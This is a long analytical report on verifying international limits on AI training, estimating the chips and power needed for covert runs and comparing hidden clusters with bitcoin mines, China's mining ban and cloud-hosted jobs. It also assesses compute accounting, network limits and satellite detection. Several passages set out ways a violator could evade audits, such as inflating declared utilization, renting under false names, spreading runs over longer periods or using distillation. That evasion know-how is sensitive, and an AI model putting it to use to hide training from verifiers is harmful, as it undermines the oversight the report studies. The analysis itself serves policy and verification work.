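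The test is also partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated the number of chips at Omaha from an estimate of the site's power. It based that estimate on cooling equipment, filings and satellite images, inferred which chips Google was likely to have installed, and divided the total by the power each chip needs. Agreement with the formula therefore mostly shows that two sets of analysts use similar power figures for similar chips. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Abilene is better documented, with six sources that put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts.

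The chip counts are more reliable than the megawatt figures, because Meta reported both the computing and the chip-hours for a run it had carried out. With all the errors combined, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three for a given total of FLOP. That error is small compared with the thousandfold spread between the published bans.

### Taking longer over it

The violator can choose to train for more or less than 90 days. Doubling the running time halves the number of chips needed, and the power and floor space fall accordingly.

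| Training FLOP | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 370 H100s, 0.5 MW | 92 H100s, 0.12 MW | 46 H100s, 0.06 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,700 H100s, 5 MW | 920 H100s, 1.2 MW | 460 H100s, 0.6 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 37,000 H100s, 50 MW | 9,200 H100s, 12 MW | 4,600 H100s, 6 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 370,000 H100s, 500 MW | 92,000 H100s, 120 MW | 46,000 H100s, 60 MW |

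A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, larger than the estimate for GPT-5, needs about as much power when spread over two years as a run a tenth of its size needs over 90 days. The longer schedule doesn't change the total electricity used, about 110 gigawatt-hours, but the operator needs a smaller power connection and cooling plant.

The slower run is also much cheaper to set up. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, the 90-day cluster would cost about $1.5 billion and the two-year cluster less than $200 million. The estimate is for very large sites, so a small one might cost more per megawatt.

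The violator mainly gives up progress in algorithms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. By the end of a two-year training run, someone using the latest methods could match the covert model with about a ninth of the computing. The covert model may therefore be out of date when it is finished if companies elsewhere are building large models under licence, but it may still be the strongest in the world if the agreement has stopped everyone else.

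The same threefold rate limits how long a run is worth stretching. Suppose a violator wants a model of a certain ability by a fixed date, with as few chips as possible. Starting later means better methods and so less computing, but it also leaves less time to do it. If the run lasts *T* years and ends on the date, the number of chips needed is proportional to

*3<sup>T</sup> ÷ T*

The number of chips needed is smallest when *T* is 1 ÷ ln 3, or about eleven months, however far off the date is. With two years available, the violator's best plan is to wait thirteen months and then train for eleven. That would take about 3,000 H100s, compared with 4,600 for a run filling the whole two years. Any run of six to eighteen months needs at most a sixth more chips than the minimum, while a 90-day run needs about three-quarters more.

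This calculation assumes that methods keep improving and that the violator learns of the improvements. A strong agreement might undermine both assumptions, for instance by restricting research. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best length for a training run would rise to about two and a half years, and the cluster could spread its work over that time. An agreement that slows research to prevent dangerous models would therefore also make slow covert runs more worthwhile. Verifiers should probably not assume that violators will build large clusters to finish quickly.

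A longer training run leaves more time for discovery. Suppose that each quarter there is a 5% chance that an employee talks or an official asks an awkward question (the figure is invented). Over two years, the chance of exposure is about a third. The smaller site employs fewer people, which offsets some of the added risk.

Equipment failures are less of an obstacle to training slowly on fewer chips than they might seem. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to chips and time, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have about 1,600 of them whether it lasted three months or two years. Each failure would stop 4,600 chips in the two-year run, compared with 37,000 in the three-month run.

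Repairs still need people and parts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 220 of 419 training interruptions to faulty chips and chip memory, which suggests about 800 such faults in a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A restart would clear some, but others would need a new chip. A cluster of 4,600 chips could lose a noticeable share of them before the run finished. If the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the operators would have to stockpile spares in advance or let the run slow as chips failed.

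## Comparing a cluster with bitcoin mines and industrial sites of its size

To build a reference class for a cluster, an analyst has to count the legitimate sites in each size band and work out what the owner of a disguised cluster would have to explain to a utility or an inspector. Public statistics rarely sort sites by power use, so the available figures either come from partial lists or are upper limits.

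A plausible cover business must also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than by night, while a training cluster draws nearly the same amount at all hours. That rules out most offices and shops, and leaves data centers, bitcoin mines, heavily refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously.

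### An upper limit for each size

An industry's total electricity use limits how many sites of a given size it can have. Bitcoin miners were using about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to preliminary figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). That is an average of about 21,700 megawatts, enough for at most about 2,170 mines drawing 10 megawatts or more each.

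The same division works for any group of users whose total is known. American demand averages about 450,000 megawatts, according to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). (The EIA is the federal Energy Information Administration.)

| All-in power | Largest 90-day run on H100s | Mines worldwide, at most | US loads of every kind, at most | Ordinary sites with steady loads |
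|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 217,000 | 4,500,000 | Refrigerated shops, telecom equipment, 24-hour businesses |
| 1 MW | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 21,700 | 450,000 | Cold stores, large hospitals, supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
| 10 MW | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,170 | 45,000 | Paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, university campuses |
| 100 MW | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 217 | 4,500 | Large mines, smelters, the biggest process plants |
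| 500 MW | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 43 | 900 | The largest mines and smelters |

The upper limits in both columns overstate the number of similar sites. Each row is calculated as if sites of that size used all the electricity, though real mines vary in size, and the American column includes electricity used by homes. If a tenth of the world's bitcoin mining power went to sites of about 1 megawatt, which is only a guess, there would be about 2,200 such mines.

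Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, quoted earlier, that millions of American commercial customers have loads around 100 kilowatts is too high. Two million steady loads of that size would take 200,000 megawatts, close to half of all American demand. Their source is a federal count of commercial buildings, most of which must use much less. The number is more likely in the hundreds of thousands, which is still far too many to visit.

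### The known bitcoin mines

By February 2024, the EIA had identified 137 American bitcoin mines. It knew the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts, an average of 102 megawatts each.

That average is a poor guide to a typical mine. The EIA describes sites with 10,000 to 20,000 mining machines, which would draw 30 to 60 megawatts at roughly 3 kilowatts each, a usual figure for recent models. The largest sites have as many as 100,000 machines. The operators of two mines at Rockdale, Texas, estimate that each could need up to 500 megawatts. If three-quarters of the 101 sites averaged 45 megawatts, the remaining quarter would have to average about 270 megawatts to reach the total.

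The list probably includes most of the big mines. The EIA estimates that the 101 sites use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, assuming they run at 80% of capacity. Its separate estimate for all bitcoin mining in the country is 25 to 91 terawatt-hours, so the list is unlikely to be missing many large mines. It could be missing many small ones, since a thousand mines of 1 megawatt would add only a tenth to the listed capacity, well within the uncertainty of the total.

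Small mines are hard to list because they leave few records. The EIA relied on trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, and a small private operator may appear in none of these. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that smaller facilities often need no local permit, while private contracts with utilities often conceal how much power larger ones use. The machines are also modular, so an operator can pack them into containers and move them to where electricity is cheaper.

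The EIA planned to fill the gaps with a compulsory monthly survey in 2024 but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of the size of mining operations as one option for the federal government.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 mining firms for its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Together they had 7,300 megawatts of capacity in mid-2024, and about 48% of the world's mining speed. That is an average of about 149 megawatts per firm, but a firm may own many sites. The Centre warns that American firms are overrepresented and that Russia, Africa and parts of Asia are probably underrepresented.

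The number of genuine mines also changes with the price of bitcoin. Mining's electricity use rose by 38% in the 18 months to December 2025. Bitcoin then fell to about half its October 2025 peak, and owners of older machines began switching them off. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts the network's total computing speed in mid-2026 about 12% below its December peak. Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners.

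### Telling a mine from an AI cluster

From outside, a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster both show a large electrical yard and a lot of waste heat. Mining machines can run in basic buildings with simple cooling, while AI servers need more reliable power and more careful engineering, and dense AI racks need liquid cooling. A mining machine needs only a little data from a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work, but training chips need fast links to one another. By Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 10-megawatt AI site would cost about $300 million, far more than a mine of the same power.

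Some of these differences can't be seen from the street or from orbit, because network cables are indoors and, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the traffic between training chips never leaves the building. Heat is easier to see. SatVu sells thermal satellite images, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) includes one of a Rockdale mine in which the company can tell which substations and cooling units are running. Such images can show how much of a site is in use, but a megawatt of heat from mining looks much like a megawatt from training.

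A mine's accounts are more revealing. At the rates Philpot reports for mid-2026, a 10-megawatt mine with machines of average efficiency for mid-2024 would earn about $11,000 a day. Its electricity would also cost about $11,000 a day at $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price that miners reported to Cambridge, and it would still have to pay for wages and repairs. A site that ran at full power when earnings were this low would need newer machines or unusually cheap power, and a verifier could ask to see evidence of either. Running constantly is weaker evidence of a covert cluster in years when mining is more profitable. The miners that Cambridge surveyed reported cutting their use by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023, probably less than 2% of their consumption, so an honest mine may also run almost continuously.

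Mining pools pay miners according to proof of the work their machines have done, so a pool can measure how fast a miner is computing. An inspector could ask a mine to direct its machines to a test server for an hour, then check that the measured speed matches the site's power use. AI chips are far too slow at the mining calculation to pass. Mining machines elsewhere could do the calculation instead, so the inspector would also want to see the site's load fall when the operator switched its machines off on request. The host country would have to consent to the test, but if it did, even a thousand mines would be a manageable reference class, because very few honest ones would fail.

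Miners are making the distinction harder to draw by moving into AI. In mid-2024, the firms in Cambridge's survey used less than half a percent of their power capacity for AI and similar computing. By its second survey, about 10% of firms had given some power to AI, and more than 40% of the rest were definitely exploring it. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in announced contracts for such computing among listed mining companies. Liquid-cooling equipment arriving at a mine may therefore be part of an ordinary conversion. Under an agreement, the owner would have to declare the converted site, and the verifier would then have to find out what its chips were training.

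### Factories, hospitals and cold stores

Koopmanschap and Barten name the industrial and commercial sites that resemble a cluster at each size but do not count them. The federal building survey they rely on sorts buildings by floor area instead of electrical load.

Cooling equipment gives a rough substitute. By their figures, packaged air-conditioning units like those a 100-kilowatt cluster would use serve 43% of American commercial buildings. Central chillers, the equipment expected at 1 megawatt, serve only 3%, but that is still 100,000 or more of the country's several million commercial buildings.

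The same arithmetic weakens one of their arguments about larger clusters. They consider cooling towers on a 2,000-square-metre building anomalous because 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 3% of the smaller buildings is also a six-figure number of buildings. A tower alone would therefore be weak evidence, and a verifier would have to look for towers too large for the building.

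An industrial cover story also has to fit the people and goods that come and go. The count of 1-megawatt sites includes hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, but these offer little cover because they are open to the public. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and small factories are better candidates because they are closed to visitors. A cold store that draws a megawatt should have lorries at its loading bays and customers who pay to store food there. A 10-megawatt paper mill should take in truckloads of pulp or waste paper and sell paper. Tax and customs records would show whether it did.

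At 100 kilowatts, an owner has very little to explain. A business with some refrigeration and a few servers could account for the bill.

### Why large sites have little company

There are fewer honest sites at larger sizes because the total supply of electricity is limited and only certain places can deliver hundreds of megawatts to one customer. The two big mines at Rockdale stand on the site of a former aluminium smelter. A new 500-megawatt load would need a similarly large grid connection, and the grid operator would know about it early. By the time of the EIA's article, the Texas grid operator had received requests for 41,000 megawatts of new mining capacity and had approved planning studies for 9,000. Operators in its program for large flexible loads must tell the state how much power they expect to need over the next five years. A cluster posing as a 500-megawatt mine would need a cover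 story that satisfied the grid's engineers before construction began.

At the assumed 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, remote screening of the 137 known American mines would produce about seven false alarms. If the world had 21,700 mines of 1 megawatt, the same screening would produce nearly 1,100. Visiting all of those sites at New START's rate of 18 visits a year would take about 60 years.

Operators who generate their own power avoid the utility's records at any size, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Some honest miners already do this beside gas wells, burning methane that the well's owner would otherwise flare. A remote generator with a few containers next to it is therefore not suspicious in itself. Buying directly from a power station leaves more evidence. The EIA examined five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania and found that their output rose sharply from 2021, when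 miners moved in, and that the plants used a growing share of it on site. The EIA could see this because American power plants report their generation to it. A verifier would need similar reports from the other country.

### China's ban on mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a real test. According to TRT World's *US eclipses China as global hub for Bitcoin mining* (2021), Cambridge put the country's share of world mining at 75% in September 2020 and 46% in April 2021. The authorities began their crackdown in May and banned mining in June, and China's reported share was effectively zero in July and August.

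China's share of global bitcoin mining was back at 22.3% in September 2021 and was 21.1% in January 2022, second only to the United States. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which reports these figures, concludes that a substantial underground industry had formed, relying on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

The Cambridge researchers did not believe the timing, because miners could hardly have found or built that much hidden capacity within a month. The data came from mining pools, which infer a miner's location from its internet connection, and miners can disguise that with a virtual private network or similar relay. The same data gave Germany 3.1% of world mining and Ireland 2.0%, though Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either. The researchers think many Chinese miners probably never stopped, but used foreign relays while the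 ban was new and then switched back to local ones, which are faster and so earn miners slightly more.

If that is right, the zero was misleading, and an observer who relied on the pool data in August 2021 would have reported complete compliance while a large part of the industry was probably still running.

Cambridge has not updated its mining map since January 2022, so later figures come mainly from Luxor's Hashrate Index, which combines pool data with machine sales and the spread of mining software (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) puts China's share of bitcoin mining at 14.05% in the last quarter of 2025. ForkLog (2026) reports 11.7% and 12% for the first two quarters of 2026, and Philpot reports 12.2% for the third, with the amount of mining down 8% in a year.

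China's 14% share of the world's bitcoin mining would have drawn about 3,000 megawatts at the end of 2025, if Chinese machines were about as efficient as the average. That is six times the power of a 90-day training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and China had banned mining four years earlier.

The Cambridge survey of firms could not have revealed this. Its questionnaire was available in Chinese, but China was not among the 23 countries where participants reported mining. Illegal operators had no reason to volunteer, and the operators of an undeclared AI cluster would have none either.

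Published accounts contain little about how officials find illegal mines, but trouble on the electricity grid often precedes a crackdown. Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China, suffered repeated power cuts in late 2021, and then raised taxes and began pursuing unregistered operators. Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, when electricity demand was at a nine-year high, and is targeting people who mine on the residential grid. Mines that strain a local network seem to attract attention, so a 5-megawatt cluster with a properly built connection would be less likely to be noticed.

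The effects of enforcement are also hard to measure. TheMinerMag reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang in October 2025, and Philpot attributes the decline in Chinese mining to enforcement there. In December 2025, an industry figure claimed that at least 400,000 machines in China had gone dark, and the network's speed dropped by about 8%. But MEXC's *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?*, a reposted article from a cryptocurrency news site, notes that North American pools lost more speed than Chinese ones and that most recovered within days. It also suggests some miners may have switched off briefly to avoid inspectors.

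### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bitcoin mining is easy to split across sites because each machine guesses at a puzzle independently. An operator can split a 10-megawatt mine into a hundred 100-kilowatt sites and lose almost nothing except the cost of the extra premises. A training run split the same way would slow down badly unless the team used methods designed for slow network connections.

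The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that a government can miss many small sites, but weak evidence that one large site, such as a 50-megawatt hall, could stay hidden. Nobody knows how the 3,000 megawatts were divided among sites. If most of it was at sites of a megawatt or less, the case is relevant to a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which needs half a megawatt for 90 days, and perhaps to a slow run of 10<sup>25</sup>, which needs 1.2 megawatts for a year.

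China probably also searched less hard for bitcoin mines than a rival's intelligence services would for a covert AI cluster. The ban's official purpose was to limit financial risk, and a missed mine threatened nobody. Miners could buy their machines freely abroad, whereas an agreement on AI could track every new chip from the factory.

In two respects, though, a covert cluster would be harder to find than an illegal mine. A miner has to contact a pool to be paid, and without those connections Cambridge would have had no data on China. A training cluster needs no outside partner while it runs. The Chinese miners were also hiding from their own government, whereas a treaty violator might be the government itself. Philpot reports that mining in Venezuela grew by about 20% in the quarter in which the government reaffirmed its ban. A researcher quoted in the article thinks the state was probably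 responsible, because it runs most of the country's mines on power that the national grid cannot use. A government that broke an AI agreement could likewise choose the power station and decide which sites its own police inspected.

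## Judging a run hidden inside a commercial cloud

A cloud company that hosts a covert training run can openly declare its chips and its electricity use, because it only has to lie about what some of the chips are doing. An inspector at Google's data center in Omaha could count all of the roughly 199,000 H100-equivalents and still not know whether 3,700 of them, enough for a 90-day run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, were training a forbidden model.

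A training cluster disguised as a mine becomes less believable as it grows, because few real mines are very large. But large cloud companies now routinely build sites of hundreds of megawatts, and a covert run using a fiftieth of such a site would not visibly change its roof, cooling or grid connection. The verifier therefore has to distinguish the covert run from the other computing jobs in the same hall.

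### How many data centers there are

The counts quoted earlier, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, date from 2023. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) also estimated that 110 to 225 sites exceeded 100 megawatts. These ranges are 70% confidence intervals, so each had an estimated 30% chance of missing the true number.

Pilz and Heim based their figure for the largest sites on what big technology companies reported and checked it against the industry's total electricity use. Smaller sites are harder to count because public databases mostly cover colocation buildings, whose owners rent space and power to other firms, and miss many data centers that companies run for themselves. The published totals that Pilz and Heim compared with their own ranged from just under 5,000 to an implied 21,000. They also expected to have missed many sites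 in China.

Newer counts measure different things. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* reports that the research firm Synergy counted 1,136 sites belonging to the largest cloud and internet companies, with another 130 to 140 opening each year. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. Some will never open, but if developers built only half, the number of sites that size could roughly double from its 2023 level.

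Only a small fraction of the data centers above 10 megawatts held sizeable AI clusters in 2023, according to Pilz and Heim. Epoch AI's current list of 96 AI data centers is therefore closer to the relevant group. A verification agency could plausibly visit all 96 sites, but it could not visit 10,000 small data centers. The visits would confirm that the chips were there but not what they were doing.

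In a colocation data center, the landlord, the cloud company that owns the servers and the customer who rents them can be three separate firms. The landlord knows how much electricity the servers draw, the cloud company knows who rented which chips and for how long, and the customer knows what the program does. A covert run could therefore be known only to the customer or also to the cloud company, and the verifier's chances of detecting it are very different in the two cases.

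### A customer who deceives the provider

A cloud company already collects a lot of information about its customers, mostly to bill them and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts this information by how easily a customer could falsify it.

| What the provider can record | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Much of it |
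| Billing records | Type and number of chips requested, hours used | Barely or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip measurements | How busy the processor and memory are | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code and training data | Providers do not normally collect it |

Billing records are the best evidence because the provider makes them itself. The number of chips multiplied by the hours sets a ceiling on the computing a customer can have done. If a customer said it had trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider could check whether traffic between the servers fitted that claim. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large-scale training this way without reading anyone's code. Providers could not tell what data went into the model.

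The number of chips that makes a customer conspicuous depends on the provider. Pilz and Heim put a typical new data center in 2023 at 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 H100s. A customer training with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days would occupy nearly a quarter of it and pay about $14 million at the rental price of $1.80 an hour used earlier. Any provider would notice that customer. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same time takes 370 chips, about 2% of the building, and costs about $1.4 million, which is an ordinary contract for a sizable company.

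A customer therefore probably starts to stand out when it reserves around a thousand chips together for months. Plenty of honest AI companies rent that many, so a large reservation only justifies asking questions. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government. With an honest provider and a rule like that, a customer could expect to hide a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP fairly easily. To hide a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it would have to use roughly 460 chips for two years.

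The weak point is that a customer could rent under several false names. Even then, the chips would have to exchange data constantly, so a provider that checked its own network would see traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. Splitting the work between providers would avoid this, but the customer would then have to train over slow links. Providers in different countries would need to share records to notice the split.

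The usual remedy is a know-your-customer rule like those that banks follow, which would require providers to verify who is renting large amounts of computing. The US Department of Commerce proposed one for foreign customers of American providers in early 2024. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argue for leaving room to cover companies' in-house computing as well. This matters because many leading AI developers own giant data centers or have close partnerships with companies that do. If the developer and the provider are the same firm, no independent party checks how much computing the developer uses.

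### A provider or government that deceives other states

If the cloud company is part of the violation, it can falsify its records to support the cover story. Baker and colleagues plan for a worse case, in which a government directs the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the verifier together. The verifier then needs evidence that does not depend on trusting any of them.

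Compute accounting, the main proposal for supplying it, works like an audit of a warehouse. The auditor knows how much stock came in and asks where it all went. Here the stock is chip-hours, one chip running for one hour:

*unexplained chip-hours = declared chips × hours in the period − chip-hours verified as permitted work*

Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a data center would record what its chips had done, other parties would check the record, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

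A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If verifiers can confirm the use of 95% of them, about 44 million remain unexplained. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, so the remainder would be enough for a run about 40% larger. That is roughly 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-4.

At the 35% utilization assumed when converting FLOP to chips, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours. For each run size, the table shows the largest share of a year's chip-hours that can stay unexplained if verifiers want to rule out a run of that size.

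| Run to rule out | Chip-hours needed | 10,000 declared H100s | 100,000 declared H100s | 1,000,000 declared H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.8 million | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 million | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 80 million | 92% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 800 million | More than the site has | 92% | 9% |

The larger the declared fleet, the more accurate the audit has to be, because the same percentage error leaves more chips unaccounted for. Unaccounted chip-hours also add up over time, so a 5% gap at the 100,000-chip site would reach 88 million chip-hours in two years, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

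How the unexplained chip-hours are distributed also matters. Five thousand chips that nobody can account for all year would make a usable training cluster. The same number of chip-hours in gaps of a few minutes, scattered over 100,000 chips, would be much harder to use, so verifiers should ask for records of each server and not just the site's total. A violator could also combine the unexplained hours at declared sites with any undeclared chips it had. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the size of the violation the parties want to prevent.

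### Checking the register

Verifiers could learn what the chips had done by reading all the code and data, but no company or government would agree to that, because it would reveal its models and methods to rivals. Most proposals instead try to get a yes-or-no answer while revealing very little else.

One way to check the declared work is to re-run random samples of it on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides would guard. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the cloud operator controls what information leaves the room.

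Re-running a small random sample of the register's entries would probably catch invented ones, if re-running an invented entry always exposed it. If 5% of the entries were invented, the chance that 100 random entries would all be genuine is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If each entry covered 1,000 chip-hours, re-running those 100 would use only about 0.01% of the site's annual capacity. Even if only 0.9% of the entries were invented, about 500 samples would catch at least one with 99% probability. The assumption that re-running always exposes an invented entry is optimistic, because an operator might design code or data to reproduce a result it never computed, and verifiers would need extra tests for that.

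An operator could also list only genuine jobs and exaggerate how long they took. Re-running a job confirms its result but not how many hours the original took. Utilization varies from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the programmers' skill. If an operator claimed 35% but reached 40%, its jobs would finish in seven-eighths of the declared time. At the 100,000-chip site, that would free 110 million chip-hours a year, more than three times what Llama 3.1 405B used. The operator could easily explain away a five-point gap, since Meta's own two measures of utilization for that model differ by about as much.

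Baker and colleagues outline three ways to prevent this:

- Verifiers could assume that every job ran as efficiently as anyone knows how to run it, and count any additional hours as unexplained. This catches the exaggeration but also penalises honest operators. A firm that really achieved 35% when the verifiers assumed 50% would be unable to explain 30% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such firms improve their software.
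- Verifiers could use power meters to estimate how many operations the chips had performed, then compare that with what the declared jobs required. The two numbers differ even at honest sites, because training programs often repeat a calculation when that is faster than fetching a saved result. The parties would have to agree on how much repetition to allow. The energy used per operation also varies with temperature, clock speed and the amount of data moving in and out of memory.
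- Verifiers could compare each chip's pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern that its declared job should produce. An operator might still manage to finish the job in fewer hours while imitating the pattern.

All of these involve measurement error, and the margins in the table are small. While training Llama 3, Meta saw its clusters' speed vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Unless verifiers could model that variation, it alone would exceed the 0.9% margin for ruling out 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at a site with 100,000 chips. The 9% margin for 10<sup>26</sup> looks much more achievable. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to stopping a violator from matching the leading companies than to enforcing the strict limits in some draft treaties.

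### Limiting the connections between chips

Verifiers could avoid some of the accounting by making declared chips unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network connections especially promising. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything outside. Answering users' questions needs little outside traffic because the answers are short text, but training across many groups requires exchanging updates to the whole model.

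At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second, a group would need about 28 hours to send one update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each. Ordinary training needs a new update every few seconds. Decentralized training reduces the traffic by compressing updates and sending them less often. With hundredfold compression, each would take about 17 minutes to send, so the limit would slow a determined violator but not stop it.

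A group could also train a model entirely by itself. At 35% utilization, 128 H100s would need about seven years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the limit is a strong barrier for a cluster of that size. The same cluster would need less than nine months for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Another weakness of restricting chips to answering questions is that a cluster could still generate the training text for a covert distillation run elsewhere. The cluster would only be running models, so its register would be accurate and it would pass every check.

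### How close these checks are to use

Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the long term. They outline six largely independent ways of verifying large-scale AI work, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they think violators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their optimism also applies only to large-scale work, so it is little reassurance about a run on a few hundred chips.

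Scher and Thiergart write that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. They also say that most of the methods need years of research, and that proving known chips are not doing a large training run appears difficult. Verification could still be feasible sooner because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. For example, temporary access to an operator's code would make it much easier to recognise training from power measurements. How soon a check could work therefore depends heavily on how much a government would let foreign inspectors see, and a government hiding a training run would have a strong reason to cite trade secrets to limit their access.

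Precise accounting might also need a sensor or network monitor for every AI chip, so millions of them would have to be produced and installed. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Funding has been small for a job of that size. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware controls. Together, these grants would pay for about half a megawatt of AI data center.

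By 2026, some of the debate had moved from principles to engineering tests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed removing the fast network between racks and periodically wiping the racks' memory, so that an operator could not build up a model there over time. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, verifiably wiping a rack took about 24 hours, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained unwiped. No commercial cloud could accept that delay often, though keeping storage drives out of the racks might shorten it considerably. Re-running work to check it looks more practical, and is simplest when software gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reportedly trains with such software at a slowdown of about 5%.

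Governments could start sooner with whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need no new hardware. Large AI projects employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 OpenAI contributors credited on GPT-4 and 529 Meta contributors credited on Llama 3. A covert project would use a smaller and more carefully vetted team, and it will need even fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

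## Finding the size at which detection stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of limits on AI training into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, stopping newly made chips from leaving the monitored system, and finding chips already outside it. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the forbidden training run gets smaller. Inspectors can track and monitor chips one at a time whatever the limit on training, but searchers rely on spotting an unusual building, and a small cluster fits into an ordinary one.

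If the parties track every new chip from the factory, hidden clusters cannot grow, and inspectors only have to search the sites that existed when the agreement began. A list of fifty suspicious sites would then get shorter every year, but perhaps not fast enough. A covert cluster could finish a 90-day run while inspectors making 18 visits a year were on their fifth site.

### What shows from above

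Koopmanschap and Barten judge how detectable a cluster is at four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. Their main clue is cooling equipment, which they describe in detail for the three smaller sizes.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Heat | Cooling equipment outside | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers in rows on the ground, or large water-cooled chiller plants | A tower of some size on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
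| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, which hold 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Condensers for two to six small cooling units | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, which hold 58% of floor space |

The two smaller clusters can pass for a hotel and a shipping container. A 10-megawatt cluster needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower is unusual on a building that size, but it is weak evidence on its own.

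The size of the cooling towers is a better clue, because large tower arrays make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a hotel has no use for such an array. The survey figures combine towers of every size, so they do not show how many small buildings have an array that large.

Some large clusters may also have no visible cooling. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. That is probably within the size range where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect clusters. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks get denser.

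Scher and Thiergart think governments could be using satellites to look for covert AI clusters within a year, but they doubt that images are enough to tell an AI data center from any other kind, and they warn that a data center may be hard to tell from another industrial building. Infrared images might help, because a building full of busy chips stays at nearly the same temperature day and night.

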